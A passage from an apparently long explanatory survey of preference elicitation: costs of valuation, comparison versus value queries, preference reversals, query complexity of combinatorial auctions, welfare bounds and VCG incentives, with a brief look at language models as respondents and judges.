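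Finally, the researchers used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it in a simulator with patient records from April to December 2019. Measured by those weights, the new policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92% without using the weights, so most of the improvement over the current policy didn't depend on knowing all six weights precisely. The weights mattered more for who received the hearts. The new policy gave transplants to 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients on the list, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule, but gained about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart.

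## What an answer costs the agent, and how reliable it is

Query counts don't measure how hard each question is to answer. In the maintenance negotiation, the supplier, B, might have to draw up a staff roster before it could estimate the cost of weekend call-outs. If B guesses instead, the mediator still gets a number, but it may be inaccurate.

### Working out a value

In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm give the example of companies bidding to deliver a parcel. A company's cost depends on how it fits the parcel into its vehicles' routes, and finding the cheapest routes is a hard planning problem. The company can stop at any point and use the best routes it has found, but more computing might find cheaper ones. Its answer to a value query therefore depends on how long it has worked on the problem. Larson and Sandholm also show that bidders may use some of their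 computing time on their rivals' planning problems to predict their bids.

*Optimal Auction Design for Agents with Hard Valuation Problems* (Parkes, 2000) models an agent that starts with only a lower and an upper bound on an item's value. Each round of valuation work costs the agent a fixed amount and narrows the range by a fixed proportion. The work is worth doing only if it could change what the agent does. If the seller asks a fixed price above the agent's upper bound, the agent will refuse regardless of the item's exact value, so it should do no work. It should refine its estimate only while the price is close to the middle of its range. How close depends on the cost of a round, the width of the range and how much a round narrows it.

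The way an auction runs can save bidders some of this work. In Parkes's example, a program bids on a flight to Stockholm for a user who can easily give rough bounds on its value, such as $300 and $500. If the price rises in steps, the program can bid up to $300 before it asks the user to think harder, and if the price passes $500 it never has to ask. In a sealed-bid auction, the user must decide how hard to think without seeing any prices. In Parkes's simulations, where each round cut the range by 30%, the ascending auction performed best with up to about 70 bidders. With more, offering a fixed price to one bidder after another did better.

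### When rough bounds settle a comparison

An agent can often compare two options without valuing either. For example, B might have to choose between call-outs with parts (110) and call-outs with a technician (101). Both contracts include call-outs and B's costs are additive, so B can skip drawing up the roster and compare only parts with a technician. If B knows that parts would cost between 1.5 and 2.4 and a technician between 2.6 and 4, the ranges don't overlap, so it can tell that parts would cost less.

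Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, build an auctioneer on this principle. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for each bundle. If one bundle's lower bound is at least as high as another's upper bound, it concludes that the bidder likes the first at least as much as the second. It also assumes that bidders can throw away unwanted items for free, so a bundle is worth at least as much as any part of it.

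When the options are close, a comparison can take nearly as much work as two valuations. Suppose B has to plan two jobs, the cost of each is known only to within a $10,000 range, and a day's planning narrows the range for one job by 30%. If the true costs are $5,000 apart, four days on each job are always enough to separate the ranges. If they are $500 apart, it can take eleven days on each. Narrowing each range to $100, which would answer two value queries fairly precisely, takes thirteen days on each.

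Whether comparison queries save effort depends on how much easier they are to answer than value queries. Hudson and Sandholm simulated an auctioneer that alternated between the two types, and assumed that a comparison takes a tenth as much effort as a value query. With two bidders and ten items, the total effort averaged the equivalent of 324 value queries, against 361 for value queries alone and 2,046 for asking about every bundle. These figures imply about 295 queries of each type, so alternating would have taken more effort than value queries alone if a comparison had taken more than about 23% as much effort as a value query.

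### Prices that contradict choices

Researchers often assume that people find comparing options easier than stating values. Balcan and colleagues call it well known that humans are "significantly better at comparing than scoring". The prices people state can also disagree systematically with the choices they make, so an elicitor may not be able to make up for the less accurate kind of answer by asking more questions.

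Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like these:

- *The safer bet:* a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *The long shot:* a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 73% put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was much rarer, and random mistakes alone would not produce that imbalance.

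The economists Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that preference reversals came from careless answers to hypothetical questions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they repeated the experiment with and without real money at stake. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when no money was at stake and 70% of the time when it was.

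In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated why the prices people put on bets contradict their choices between them. They added a fixed sum of cash between a participant's two prices and had the participant choose between the cash and each bet. If someone prices a long shot above the cash but then chooses the cash, the price was too high, judged by their own choices. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals they analysed, and circular choices for only about a tenth. They argue that a question about dollars makes people give too much weight to the dollar prizes and too little to the odds.

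An elicitor therefore can't assume that a value query and a series of choices against cash will produce the same number, although they would for a perfectly consistent agent. Asking for the price again and averaging the answers doesn't help, because the error goes in the same direction each time. A program that relied on stated prices would tend to buy its user too many long shots. The experiments prove that at least one of the two answers misstates what the person wants, but not that the choices are right.

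### Ratings and comparisons side by side

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to either give numbers or choose between two items. To measure both groups the same way, they turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

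| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
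| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. If people compared two things by scoring each and subtracting, their comparisons should have been no more accurate than their scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge differences more directly.

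The advantage was smallest for taglines and images, the tasks that matter most for preference elicitation. These have no correct score, so the table shows how often participants disagreed with one another, and the two methods differed by only 2 and 5 percentage points. The large gaps were in tasks such as estimating distances, where a person may know which of two cities is further away with no idea of the mileage.

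The times also don't show how long a single answer took, because they cover whole tasks and the comparison version showed the items in pairs. Some of the time saved may come from less careful work. To compare two paragraphs properly, a participant has to count the spelling mistakes in both. The comparison group finished in little more than a quarter of the time, but it got 40% of its answers wrong, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

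### How much noisier ratings have to be

A rating from 0 to 100 carries more bits than a choice between two options, so comparisons have to be more accurate to compensate. Shah and colleagues calculate how much more accurate they must be, assuming that each rating is an option's true quality plus random noise and that comparisons follow the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

With n ratings spread over d options, the average squared error in an option's estimated quality is dσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. The error from n comparisons is also proportional to d/n. Once there are enough answers, which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the options are, not on the number of answers or options. The proof shows that comparisons are better when the noise in a rating is at least nine times the noise in a comparison,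 but its bounds are loose, so a smaller ratio may be enough.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a sharper threshold for options that are close together relative to the noise. Suppose a person who compares two options forms an impression of each, with independent errors of standard deviation s, and picks the one that seems better. If there are many options and both methods use the same number of answers, comparisons give a smaller squared error when the noise in a rating has a standard deviation above √(π/2) times s, about 1.25s. If people can make two comparisons in the time one rating takes, the threshold falls to 0.89s, so comparisons are better even when the noise in a rating is also s.

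A comparison gives less information about the size of the gap between two options when the gap is large. If the gap is three times the noise in the comparison, people choose the better option 99.9% of the time, and one more answer gives about 1/44 as much information about the gap as it would if the options were nearly equal. To measure gaps, an elicitor should therefore ask about close options, which are also the ones people find hardest to compare.

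Shah and colleagues tested the prediction on three tasks with known answers. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, estimated the true quantities from their answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from numbers. For piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, a small difference given how much the results varied from draw to draw. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been about equally noisy, the errors were effectively tied at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The researchers advise collecting a few answers of each kind where the truth is known and measuring the noise before choosing between them.

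In a 2010 study, Braziunas and Boutilier compared easier and harder questions in UTPREF, a program that helped 40 users look for rental housing. Simple questions with slightly ambiguous meanings worked as well as harder ones with exact meanings in the program's utility model. Precise wording may help little if it also makes a question harder to answer.

### Comparing whole course schedules

Most of the items in Shah and colleagues' tasks differed in one obvious respect. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) tested people on options that differed in many ways. They gave 132 Wharton business students a list of 25 real course sections for the coming term and ten minutes to value the ones they wanted from 1 to 100. The students could also add or subtract points for a pair of courses, for instance if they wanted only one of two accounting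 classes. A program added up the points to value any schedule of courses.

The students then chose between pairs of complete schedules, up to 19 times each, and said how strong each preference was. The reported values predicted 84.4% of the 1,661 choices. They were wrong for 8% of strong preferences, about 17% of ordinary ones and about 33% of slight ones. When they were wrong, the rejected schedule typically scored only 38 points higher than the chosen one, about a third of the value of one highly rated course.

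The students had more trouble with the sizes of their values than with the order. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices, and another contains the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The order alone shows that the first schedule is better, if the courses don't interact. But if one schedule has the student's first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices and the other has the third to seventh, the prediction depends on the sizes of the values. Predictions that relied on these sizes were 21 percentage points more likely to be wrong than those that needed only the order. Some of these pairs were closer in value, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for how close the reported values were.

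Some errors came from the form rather than the students, because it had no place to state certain preferences, such as wanting classes spread over the week. The reported values were more likely to rank two schedules wrongly when the lower-valued one had at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday and the other did not, though this finding rests on only 15 such errors. Students also made little use of the option to adjust the value of a pair of classes, and more than half never used it. A comparison between complete schedules takes all such considerations into account without the elicitor having to anticipate them.

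Budish and Kessler treat the choices as the students' true preferences, but their data show that the choices contained errors too. Two allocation methods had given 115 of the students different schedules. These students compared their two schedules at the beginning and end of the questions, with left and right swapped, and 17 (15%) chose differently the second time. If the two answers were equally reliable and their errors independent, each had about an 8% chance of being wrong. At that rate, even perfectly accurate values would have failed to predict about 8% of choices, roughly half of the failures that Budish and Kessler found. The repeated pairs may have been unusually close, and the students couldn't answer that they were indifferent. They also had nothing at stake, since the experiment didn't affect their real timetables.

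Comparing options is not always easy, but it takes people less effort than pricing everything in advance. These experiments suggest that people are good at choosing between options that differ clearly, and that both methods become unreliable when options are close.

### Language models as respondents

An elicitor can ask a language model far more questions than it could ask a person, who would get tired. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses models to answer for students choosing courses. Each student describes what they want in words, and the model answers the elicitor's questions from that description. In the paper's experiments, this made the final allocation up to 20% more efficient. The student only has to give one description, but the answers can be no more reliable than the model's interpretation of it.

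Developers also use language models to judge other models' responses, and comparisons can be less reliable than scores for this purpose. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker responses features that appeal to such judges but don't improve quality. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two responses, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately. The test measures how easily someone can mislead a judge, not how much its answers vary by chance, so it doesn't contradict the results on people. However, it does show that findings about human respondents may not apply to models.

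### When another question is worth asking

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives every question a cost, which can stand for the user's time or mental effort, or for computation. The elicitor starts with probabilities for the user's possible utility functions. The *expected value of information* of a question is how much better the elicitor's decision will be, on average, once it has the answer. A question is worth asking if this value is greater than its cost.

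For example, suppose weekend call-outs would cost B 4, and the mediator thinks their value to A is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 8. If the mediator includes call-outs without asking, the parties gain 5 − 4 = 1 on average. If it first asks A for the value, it can omit call-outs whenever the answer is below 4. This raises the average gain to 1.33, so the question is worth 0.33.

The comparison query "Would you pay 4 for call-outs?" is worth exactly as much, because it leads to the same decision. If working out an exact value costs A 0.5 and answering the comparison costs 0.1, the mediator should ask only the comparison query. If the mediator already knew that call-outs were worth between 5 and 11 to A, neither question would be worth asking, however little it cost, because no answer could change the decision.

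An elicitor can also ask for part of an answer. Hudson and Sandholm let their auctioneer ask a bidder to spend a little more time tightening one bound on the value of one bundle. In simulations with two bidders and eight items, working out every bound exactly would have taken 1,020 units of effort. The auctioneer found the best allocation with 230 units, or with 172 when it could also ask for comparisons that took a tenth of a unit each.

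A rule that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. In an example from Boutilier, six outcomes form a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05. The elicitor doesn't know which two. It can pick an even gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

Suppose the elicitor asks whether the user likes one particular outcome. Even if the answer is yes, the other favourite could be on either side, so the best gamble is worth only about 0.73 on average. The elicitor would still choose the safe alternative, so this question looks worthless, as does any other first question. But if the answers contain no errors, two or three questions always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, the total cost is at most 0.06 for a gain of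 0.20.

Boutilier solves this by planning whole sequences of questions, including what to ask after each possible answer. This takes a lot of computing, though most of it can happen before the user arrives. For a problem with four outcomes, the planning took more than three hours on a computer of the time, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The plans were approximate, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense.

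The rule also needs a figure for the cost of a question, in the same units as the value of the decision. Boutilier's simulations assume a constant cost, although people tire as they answer more questions. Many surveys instead set a fixed limit on the number of questions. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports that surveys asking people to choose between options typically stop at around ten to avoid tiring them.

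When the elicitor can ask so few questions, the choice of questions matters a great deal. Vayanos and colleagues choose them to make the final recommendation as good as possible in the worst case, rather than to learn the user's weights evenly. They apply the method to policies for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, where officials can choose between two policies but find it very hard to set out all their priorities. The elicitor can choose each question based on earlier answers or fix the whole list in advance. A fixed list suits agencies that have no computer available or want to compare different people's answers.

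## Learning every agent's utilities versus finding the best joint outcome

Learning an agent's utility function u over n items exactly means finding a function that equals u on all 2ⁿ bundles. An elicitor that divides the items between two agents with utilities f and g only has to find a bundle S that maximizes f(S) + g(the remaining items). If it has learned f and g exactly, it can compute the best split without further queries, so allocation never needs more queries than exact learning. It can need far fewer, just as Conitzer's elicitor can find an election's winner without learning every voter's ranking.

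Blum and colleagues illustrate this with a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set of items but at most $50 if even one is missing. A rival would pay no more than $50 for the whole set. Giving the collector everything produces a total value of $100. Any other split is worth at most $50 to each bidder, so its total can't exceed $100. If extra items never reduce a bundle's value, n + 2 value queries are enough to show that giving the collector everything is optimal. The elicitor asks each bidder about the full set, then asks the collector about each bundle that leaves out one item. With fifty items, this takes 52 queries. Learning the collector's value for every smaller bundle could take about 10¹⁵ queries, but those values wouldn't change the best allocation.

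Knowing one bidder's preferences also limits what the elicitor has to ask the other. Suppose one bidder wants any one of twenty known bundles and would pay nothing extra for a second. At least one optimal split gives that bidder exactly one of the twenty or nothing, and gives the other bidder the rest. The elicitor therefore needs to ask the other bidder only 21 value queries, however complicated that bidder's utility is.

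### Easy to allocate, hard to learn

The collector's utility may be hard to learn simply because it has no short description. Blum and colleagues therefore look for the same gap among utilities that are easy to describe. They use the agents described earlier who want at least a certain number of items and don't care which, except that one set of exactly that size is worth nothing. With twenty items, learning such an agent's utility exactly can take 167,960 value queries. Dividing the items between two such agents, say Carol and Dan, takes about nine:

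1. The elicitor finds how many items Carol needs. Bisection takes five queries. If one of them happened to hit Carol's exceptional set, the number will look one too high, so a sixth query checks a different set that is one item smaller.
2. It finds two bundles of the right size that Carol wants. It picks any three and asks about two of them. At most one of the three can be the exception, so if one of the two is worth nothing, the third must be good.
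3. It asks Dan about the items left over from the first good bundle. If Dan wants them, both agents are satisfied. If not, the elicitor gives Carol the second good bundle and Dan the rest, without asking anything more.

The last step works because Dan can reject the first set of leftovers for only two reasons. The leftovers may be Dan's own exceptional set, in which case Dan will want the new leftovers, which are a different set of the same size. Otherwise, Dan needs more items than Carol can spare, so no split can satisfy both, and satisfying Carol alone is the best possible result.

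Two of Angluin's shoe buyers are even easier to satisfy, because the elicitor can give each one a complete pair without asking anything. When there are fifty shoes, learning just one buyer's utility takes millions of queries.

The gap also appears in a class of preferences that economists often use. An agent has *gross substitutes* preferences if a rise in the price of some items never makes it drop an item whose own price has stayed the same. Skis and snowboards can fit this pattern, but skis and ski boots don't. Balcan, Constantin and colleagues (2011) show in *Learning Valuation Functions* that an elicitor with polynomially many value queries can't estimate every such utility on every bundle to within a factor much better than √n, which is ten for 100 items. Yet polynomially many demand queries are enough to find the best allocation. Blumrosen and Nisan note that, for this class, an elicitor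 can replace each demand query with polynomially many value queries, so polynomially many value queries are also enough to find it.

### Easy to learn approximately, hard to allocate

Approximate learning can be easy when allocation is hard. Blum and colleagues arrange n items in a square grid. A row bidder will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a complete row, and a column bidder will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a complete column. Every row crosses every column, so no split satisfies both. They then toss a coin for each item. The row bidder will now also pay $1 for any bundle that contains all the items that landed heads, and the column bidder for any bundle that contains all the items that landed tails. The elicitor can now satisfy both bidders, but almost certainly has to find that exact split to do so.

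Suppose the elicitor knows everything except how the coins fell. Asking the row bidder about a bundle with a complete row reveals nothing. Any other bundle is missing at least one item from each row, and is worth $1 only if all the missing items are tails. The chance of that is at most 1 in 2^√n, so the elicitor needs at least about ½ × 2^√n value queries on average. For 900 items in a 30-by-30 grid, that is more than 500 million queries.

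As with the shoe buyer's utility, the elicitor can approximately learn these two utilities with only polynomially many queries if it also sees the values of random bundles. But it may still get a few bundles wrong, and these can include the two it needs for the best allocation.

Demand queries don't solve the problem either. Because the heads make up about half of all the items, together they rarely cost less than the cheapest row, so the row bidder nearly always answers with a row. On the 30-by-30 grid, the elicitor still needs at least 17 million queries on average.

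The hidden bundles are hard to find because they are large. If the bidders want only small bundles, the elicitor can split the items at random. Suppose there are 64 items and each of the two bidders wants one of many bundles of at most three items. A random split gives both bidders the bundles they would get in the best allocation with a probability of at least 1/64, because at most six items have to go to the right bidder. The best of 300 random splits is therefore optimal with a probability of about 99%. Checking these splits takes 600 value queries, and the elicitor can choose all the queries in advance.

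### When easy allocation makes learning easy

An elicitor can sometimes use a fast allocation procedure to learn agents' utilities quickly. Suppose an agent has a private list of bundles and is satisfied with anything that contains at least one of them. The elicitor has found part of the list and needs to check whether any bundles are missing.

Blum and colleagues have the elicitor invent a second agent, who is satisfied with a bundle exactly when the items outside it contain none of the bundles the elicitor has listed so far. The elicitor then runs its allocation procedure on both agents, answering the invented agent's queries itself. If it finds a split that satisfies both, the real agent's share must contain a bundle not yet on the list, which the elicitor can isolate by removing items one at a time. If no split satisfies both, the list is complete.

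If finding an allocation takes M queries and the agent's list has t bundles, learning the list takes roughly t(M + n) queries. This requires that the allocation procedure work for the invented bidders as well as the real ones, and that removing a bundle from an agent's list leave an agent of the same kind. Carol and Dan don't meet the second condition, because removing a bundle would give them two exceptional sets instead of one.

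### Using one agent's values as another's prices

In the maintenance negotiation, a single demand query can replace all the questions the mediator would otherwise ask A. Once the mediator has learned B's additive utility from three value queries, it presents B's costs to A as prices (4 for call-outs, 2 for parts and 3 for a technician) and asks which terms A would buy. A's gain from each contract then equals the two parties' total gain, so A picks the contract with the highest total, which includes all three terms and yields 16 − 9 = 7. The mediator has found the efficient contract in four questions without learning any of A's values.

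The same method works for n terms with n value queries and one demand query, as long as one of the two parties has an additive utility. For fifty terms, it takes 51 queries. But the final demand query could be very hard to answer, since A has to find its favourite among about 10¹⁵ contracts.

Value queries can't always replace a demand query efficiently. In an example from Blumrosen and Nisan, a bidder values every bundle at $2 per item, except that one hidden bundle of exactly half the items is worth an extra $2. A second bidder, whose utility the elicitor knows, values every bundle at $2 per item plus $1. The best allocation gives the first bidder the hidden bundle. With fifty items, finding it could take about 126 trillion value queries. But if the elicitor prices each item slightly above $2, the hidden bundle is the only one the first bidder would buy, so one demand query reveals it.

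For other utilities, demand queries add very little to value queries. *One Action Too Many* (2025) constructs submodular functions with a hidden set of half the items, for which 12 value queries are enough to answer any demand query.

### Every exact procedure finds prices

Some allocation problems are hard whatever kinds of question the elicitor asks. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. At *supporting prices*, no agent would prefer a different bundle to its own, and no other allocation would earn the seller more. Prices can differ between agents, and a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices.

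For example, the auctioneer could charge the collector $50 for the full set and nothing for any smaller bundle, and charge the rival $50 for any bundle. The collector gains $50 by buying the full set and at most $50 by taking a smaller bundle. The rival can't gain by buying anything, and no other allocation earns the auctioneer more than $50. These prices therefore prove that giving everything to the collector is optimal.

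Nisan and Segal construct the prices from what the elicitor still doesn't know when it stops. For any alternative allocation, they take the most each agent could gain by switching to it under any utility function that fits the agent's answers. The agents' utilities are separate, so all these largest gains could occur together. The chosen allocation must be the best even in that case, so the gains can't add up to more than zero. If the auctioneer uses them as the price differences between the two allocations, no agent gains by switching and the auctioneer doesn't earn more. In the maintenance negotiation, a mediator might know that call-outs are worth at least 5 to A and cost B at most 4.5. At any price between 4.5 and 5, A would want them and B would be willing to provide them.

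In the worst case, the prices contain as much information as one bidder's whole utility function. Suppose any change in the split that makes one bidder better off makes the other worse off by the same amount. Every split then has the same total value, and the supporting prices must match the first bidder's values up to a constant. An elicitor that has to allow for this case needs a price for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 bundles.

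Accepting an imperfect allocation may not reduce the communication needed by much. With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the best possible total utility. Guaranteeing more than half for arbitrary utilities can require about 138 billion bits of communication for forty items, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years to type. For some probability distributions over utilities, even the average communication grows exponentially with the number of items.

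An elicitor therefore needs to know something about the form of the bidders' utilities. If all the items are identical, for example, approximation greatly reduces how much the bidders have to report. Suppose two bidders each value a million units at $1 million in total, and each rounds its values to the nearest $10,000. Each bidder has to report only the quantities at which its rounded value rises. There are at most 100 of these, and reporting them takes about 2,000 bits. The resulting split is at most $20,000 worse than the best one.

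### Stopping a learning algorithm early

An elicitor can also start learning the bidders' utilities and stop as soon as it knows enough to find the best joint outcome. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, show how to do this with any algorithm that learns from value and equivalence queries. An equivalence query asks bidders to check a complete description of their preferences, which they would find hard, so Lahaie and Parkes replace it with a question about prices.

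The elicitor runs a learning algorithm for each bidder until it has a guess at every bidder's utility function. It computes the best allocation for these guesses, along with supporting prices, and asks each bidder whether it would choose its proposed bundle at those prices. If they all say yes, the allocation is optimal for their true utilities, even if the guesses are wrong. If a bidder names a bundle it prefers, the elicitor's guess about that bidder must be wrong for at least one of the two bundles. The elicitor finds the mistake with two value queries, and the learning algorithm uses the mistake to improve the guess.

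The elicitor could offer the collector and the rival the prices described above while still wrongly believing that the collector would pay nothing for an incomplete set. Both bidders would accept, and the elicitor could stop.

The method also works for the row and column bidders because it can set a separate price for each bundle. On the 30-by-30 grid, each bidder has a list of 31 acceptable bundles. The elicitor needs at most 63 rounds of price proposals and about 28,000 value queries per bidder, compared with at least 17 million queries when it can price only individual items.

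This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's result, because Lahaie and Parkes let the number of queries grow with the length of the bidders' descriptions, which can be exponential in the worst case. The elicitor may then have to learn everything before it can stop. Bundle prices can also take a long time to communicate. Lahaie and Parkes send them as a compact formula. But Blumrosen and Nisan construct cases in which listing the bundle prices takes exponentially long, even though using item prices would find the best allocation quickly.

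Even after the questions end, finding the best allocation may take a lot of computation. With many bidders, the problem is NP-hard even if each wants only one known bundle, so no known method is fast in every case. Nisan and Segal consider communication the more serious obstacle in practice, since computers can often solve problems with hundreds of items.

### How much welfare value queries can guarantee

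If finding the best allocation takes too many queries, an elicitor can aim for a guaranteed share of the best total value. For submodular bidders, who value extra items less when they already have others, a simple method guarantees half. The elicitor goes through the items one at a time and gives each to the bidder who would gain most from it, given the items that bidder already has. With fifty items and two bidders, this takes 100 value queries.

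A better method guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum welfare for any number of submodular bidders. Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007), in *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that guaranteeing any larger fixed share takes exponentially many value queries.

Their argument is easiest to follow with two bidders who have the same utility function. The items belong to two equal groups, which the elicitor doesn't know. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the two groups that a bundle contains. There are two possible formulas for its value:

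- If the value is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the elicitor could give each bidder one whole group, worth 1 to each.
- If the value is 1 − (1 − x̄)², where x̄ is the average of x₁ and x₂, the two bidders can get at most 0.75 each on average.

The formulas give the same value whenever x₁ equals x₂. With many items, almost any bundle the elicitor asks about will contain nearly equal shares of the hidden groups. Mirrokni and colleagues adjust the formulas slightly so that they also match on these bundles. The elicitor then can't tell which formula is correct or find the groups, so it can't guarantee more than 75% of the best total. With more bidders, the limit falls towards 63%.

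With polynomially many value queries, an elicitor can guarantee 63% of the best total for submodular utilities, even though it can't always estimate those utilities accurately. *Submodular approximation* (2008) proves that this many queries aren't enough to estimate all submodular functions on every bundle to within a factor much smaller than √(n/ln n), which is about 33 for 10,000 items.

The table combines the bounds from Mirrokni and colleagues with those that Blumrosen and Nisan collected. It gives the shares that polynomially many queries can guarantee for any number of bidders. Entries that depend on n omit constant factors.

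| Bidders' utilities | Value queries | Demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | all of the best total | all of the best total |
| Submodular | 63% | slightly more than 63% |
| Subadditive | about 1/√n | 50% |
| Any utility that never falls as items are added | between √(log n)/n and (log n)/n | about 1/√n |

With k bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees a share of 1/k, which can be better than the figures in the last two rows.

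An auctioneer may not need to see individual bidders' values. In *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem under Bandit Feedback* (2026), the auctioneer tries a series of allocations and observes only a noisy measure of the bidders' total welfare. The paper bounds how much welfare the auctioneer loses while learning which allocations are nearly optimal.

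### Reasons to misreport

All these results assume that agents answer truthfully. But if an agent's answers affect what it receives, it may do better by lying. This can happen even with only one agent, because a false answer can lead the elicitor to ask later questions that benefit the agent more.

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, give an example from experiments on beliefs. Suppose a participant thinks event X has a 30% chance and event Y a 70% chance. The first question offers $1 if X happens or $1 if Y happens. If the participant chooses Y, the experimenter tests how strong that belief is by offering $1.50 on X or $0.75 on Y. If the participant chooses X, the next question offers $0.75 on X or $1.50 on Y. The experimenter pays out on one of the two choices at random. Answering truthfully earns 61 cents on average, but choosing X first and then Y earns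 67.5 cents.

Echenique and Prasad also show how an experimenter can use bisection to find the guaranteed sum that a participant considers as good as a gamble. The experimenter bases the payment only on the participant's final decision, in a way that makes truthful answers the best strategy. The number of questions needed to find the sum to within ε grows only as log(1/ε).

When several bidders compete, they have a reason to exaggerate their values if the items are free, and to understate them if each bidder pays the value it reports. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments* avoid both problems by charging each bidder for the loss it causes the others. The payment is the highest total value the others could have achieved without that bidder, minus the total value they get in the chosen allocation. If the rival values the full set at exactly $50, the collector pays $50, because the rival would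 have received everything without the collector. Claiming that the set is worth $200 instead of $100 wouldn't change the collector's payment.

Under VCG, a bidder's gain equals the total welfare of the chosen allocation minus an amount that depends only on the other bidders' answers. Because the bidder can't change that amount, the bidder does best if the elicitor finds the allocation with the highest total welfare. To calculate the payments for k bidders, the elicitor solves the original allocation problem and k more, each leaving out one bidder. If finding one allocation takes polynomially many queries, the whole process does too.

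Blum and colleagues make the conditions for this explicit:

- Each bidder knows its own values, which don't depend on the other bidders.
- Each bidder cares only about its own bundle and not about who gets the other items.
- Each bidder tries to maximise the value of its bundle minus its payment.
- The other bidders answer truthfully.
- The elicitor finds the exact best allocation.

The fourth condition matters because the elicitor's questions can reveal other bidders' answers. If a rival always drops out after a certain series of questions, a bidder might gain by giving false answers that cause the elicitor to ask that series. Truthfulness under VCG is therefore an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning it is each bidder's best strategy if the others are truthful, whatever their utilities are. It is not a *dominant strategy*, which would be best however the others behaved.

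Meeting the fifth condition can require a huge number of queries for a tiny improvement. In another example from Blum and colleagues, twenty items are worth $1, $2, $4 and so on to both bidders, but each bidder values one bundle at 50 cents more. Finding the best split can take more than a million value queries, although every split is within $1 of the best total of about $1 million. But if the elicitor settles for a nearly optimal split, VCG payments may no longer make bidders truthful. A bidder who expects the elicitor to miss the best split could gain by giving a false answer that leads the elicitor to that split, because the bidder's gain rises with the total.

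VCG can also make a mediator lose money. In the maintenance negotiation, A would pay 9, B's cost of providing the full contract. B would receive 16, the contract's value to A. The mediator would have to supply the remaining 7.

Finding the exact best allocation requires exponential communication for the usual classes of preferences other than gross substitutes, so VCG is often impractical. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, reports that for submodular bidders, the best known deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees only about √(log n/n) of the best total value, ignoring constant factors. A constant share is possible without requiring truthfulness.

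Making truthfulness a dominant strategy is harder still. Qiu proves that no deterministic method with polynomial communication can do this and also guarantee a constant fraction of the highest possible total value, even for gross substitutes. The proof assumes that truthful bidders never lose by taking part and that the auctioneer never pays them.

Qiu also finds a randomised method for two submodular bidders that guarantees about 62% of the best total on average and makes truthfulness a dominant strategy. The auctioneer gives away some of the items at random, then asks both bidders how much each remaining item would be worth to them on top of what they were just given. For each item, the bidder who names the higher figure may buy it at the other's figure. Each bidder then buys whichever of these items it wants.

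## Auctions and course allocation that choose their questions

Actual bidders' preferences may be easier to learn than the worst cases suggest. Since 2001, researchers have built auction mechanisms that choose each question to help determine the final allocation. Nearly all the tests have used simulated bidders.

### Working down from the bidders' favourites

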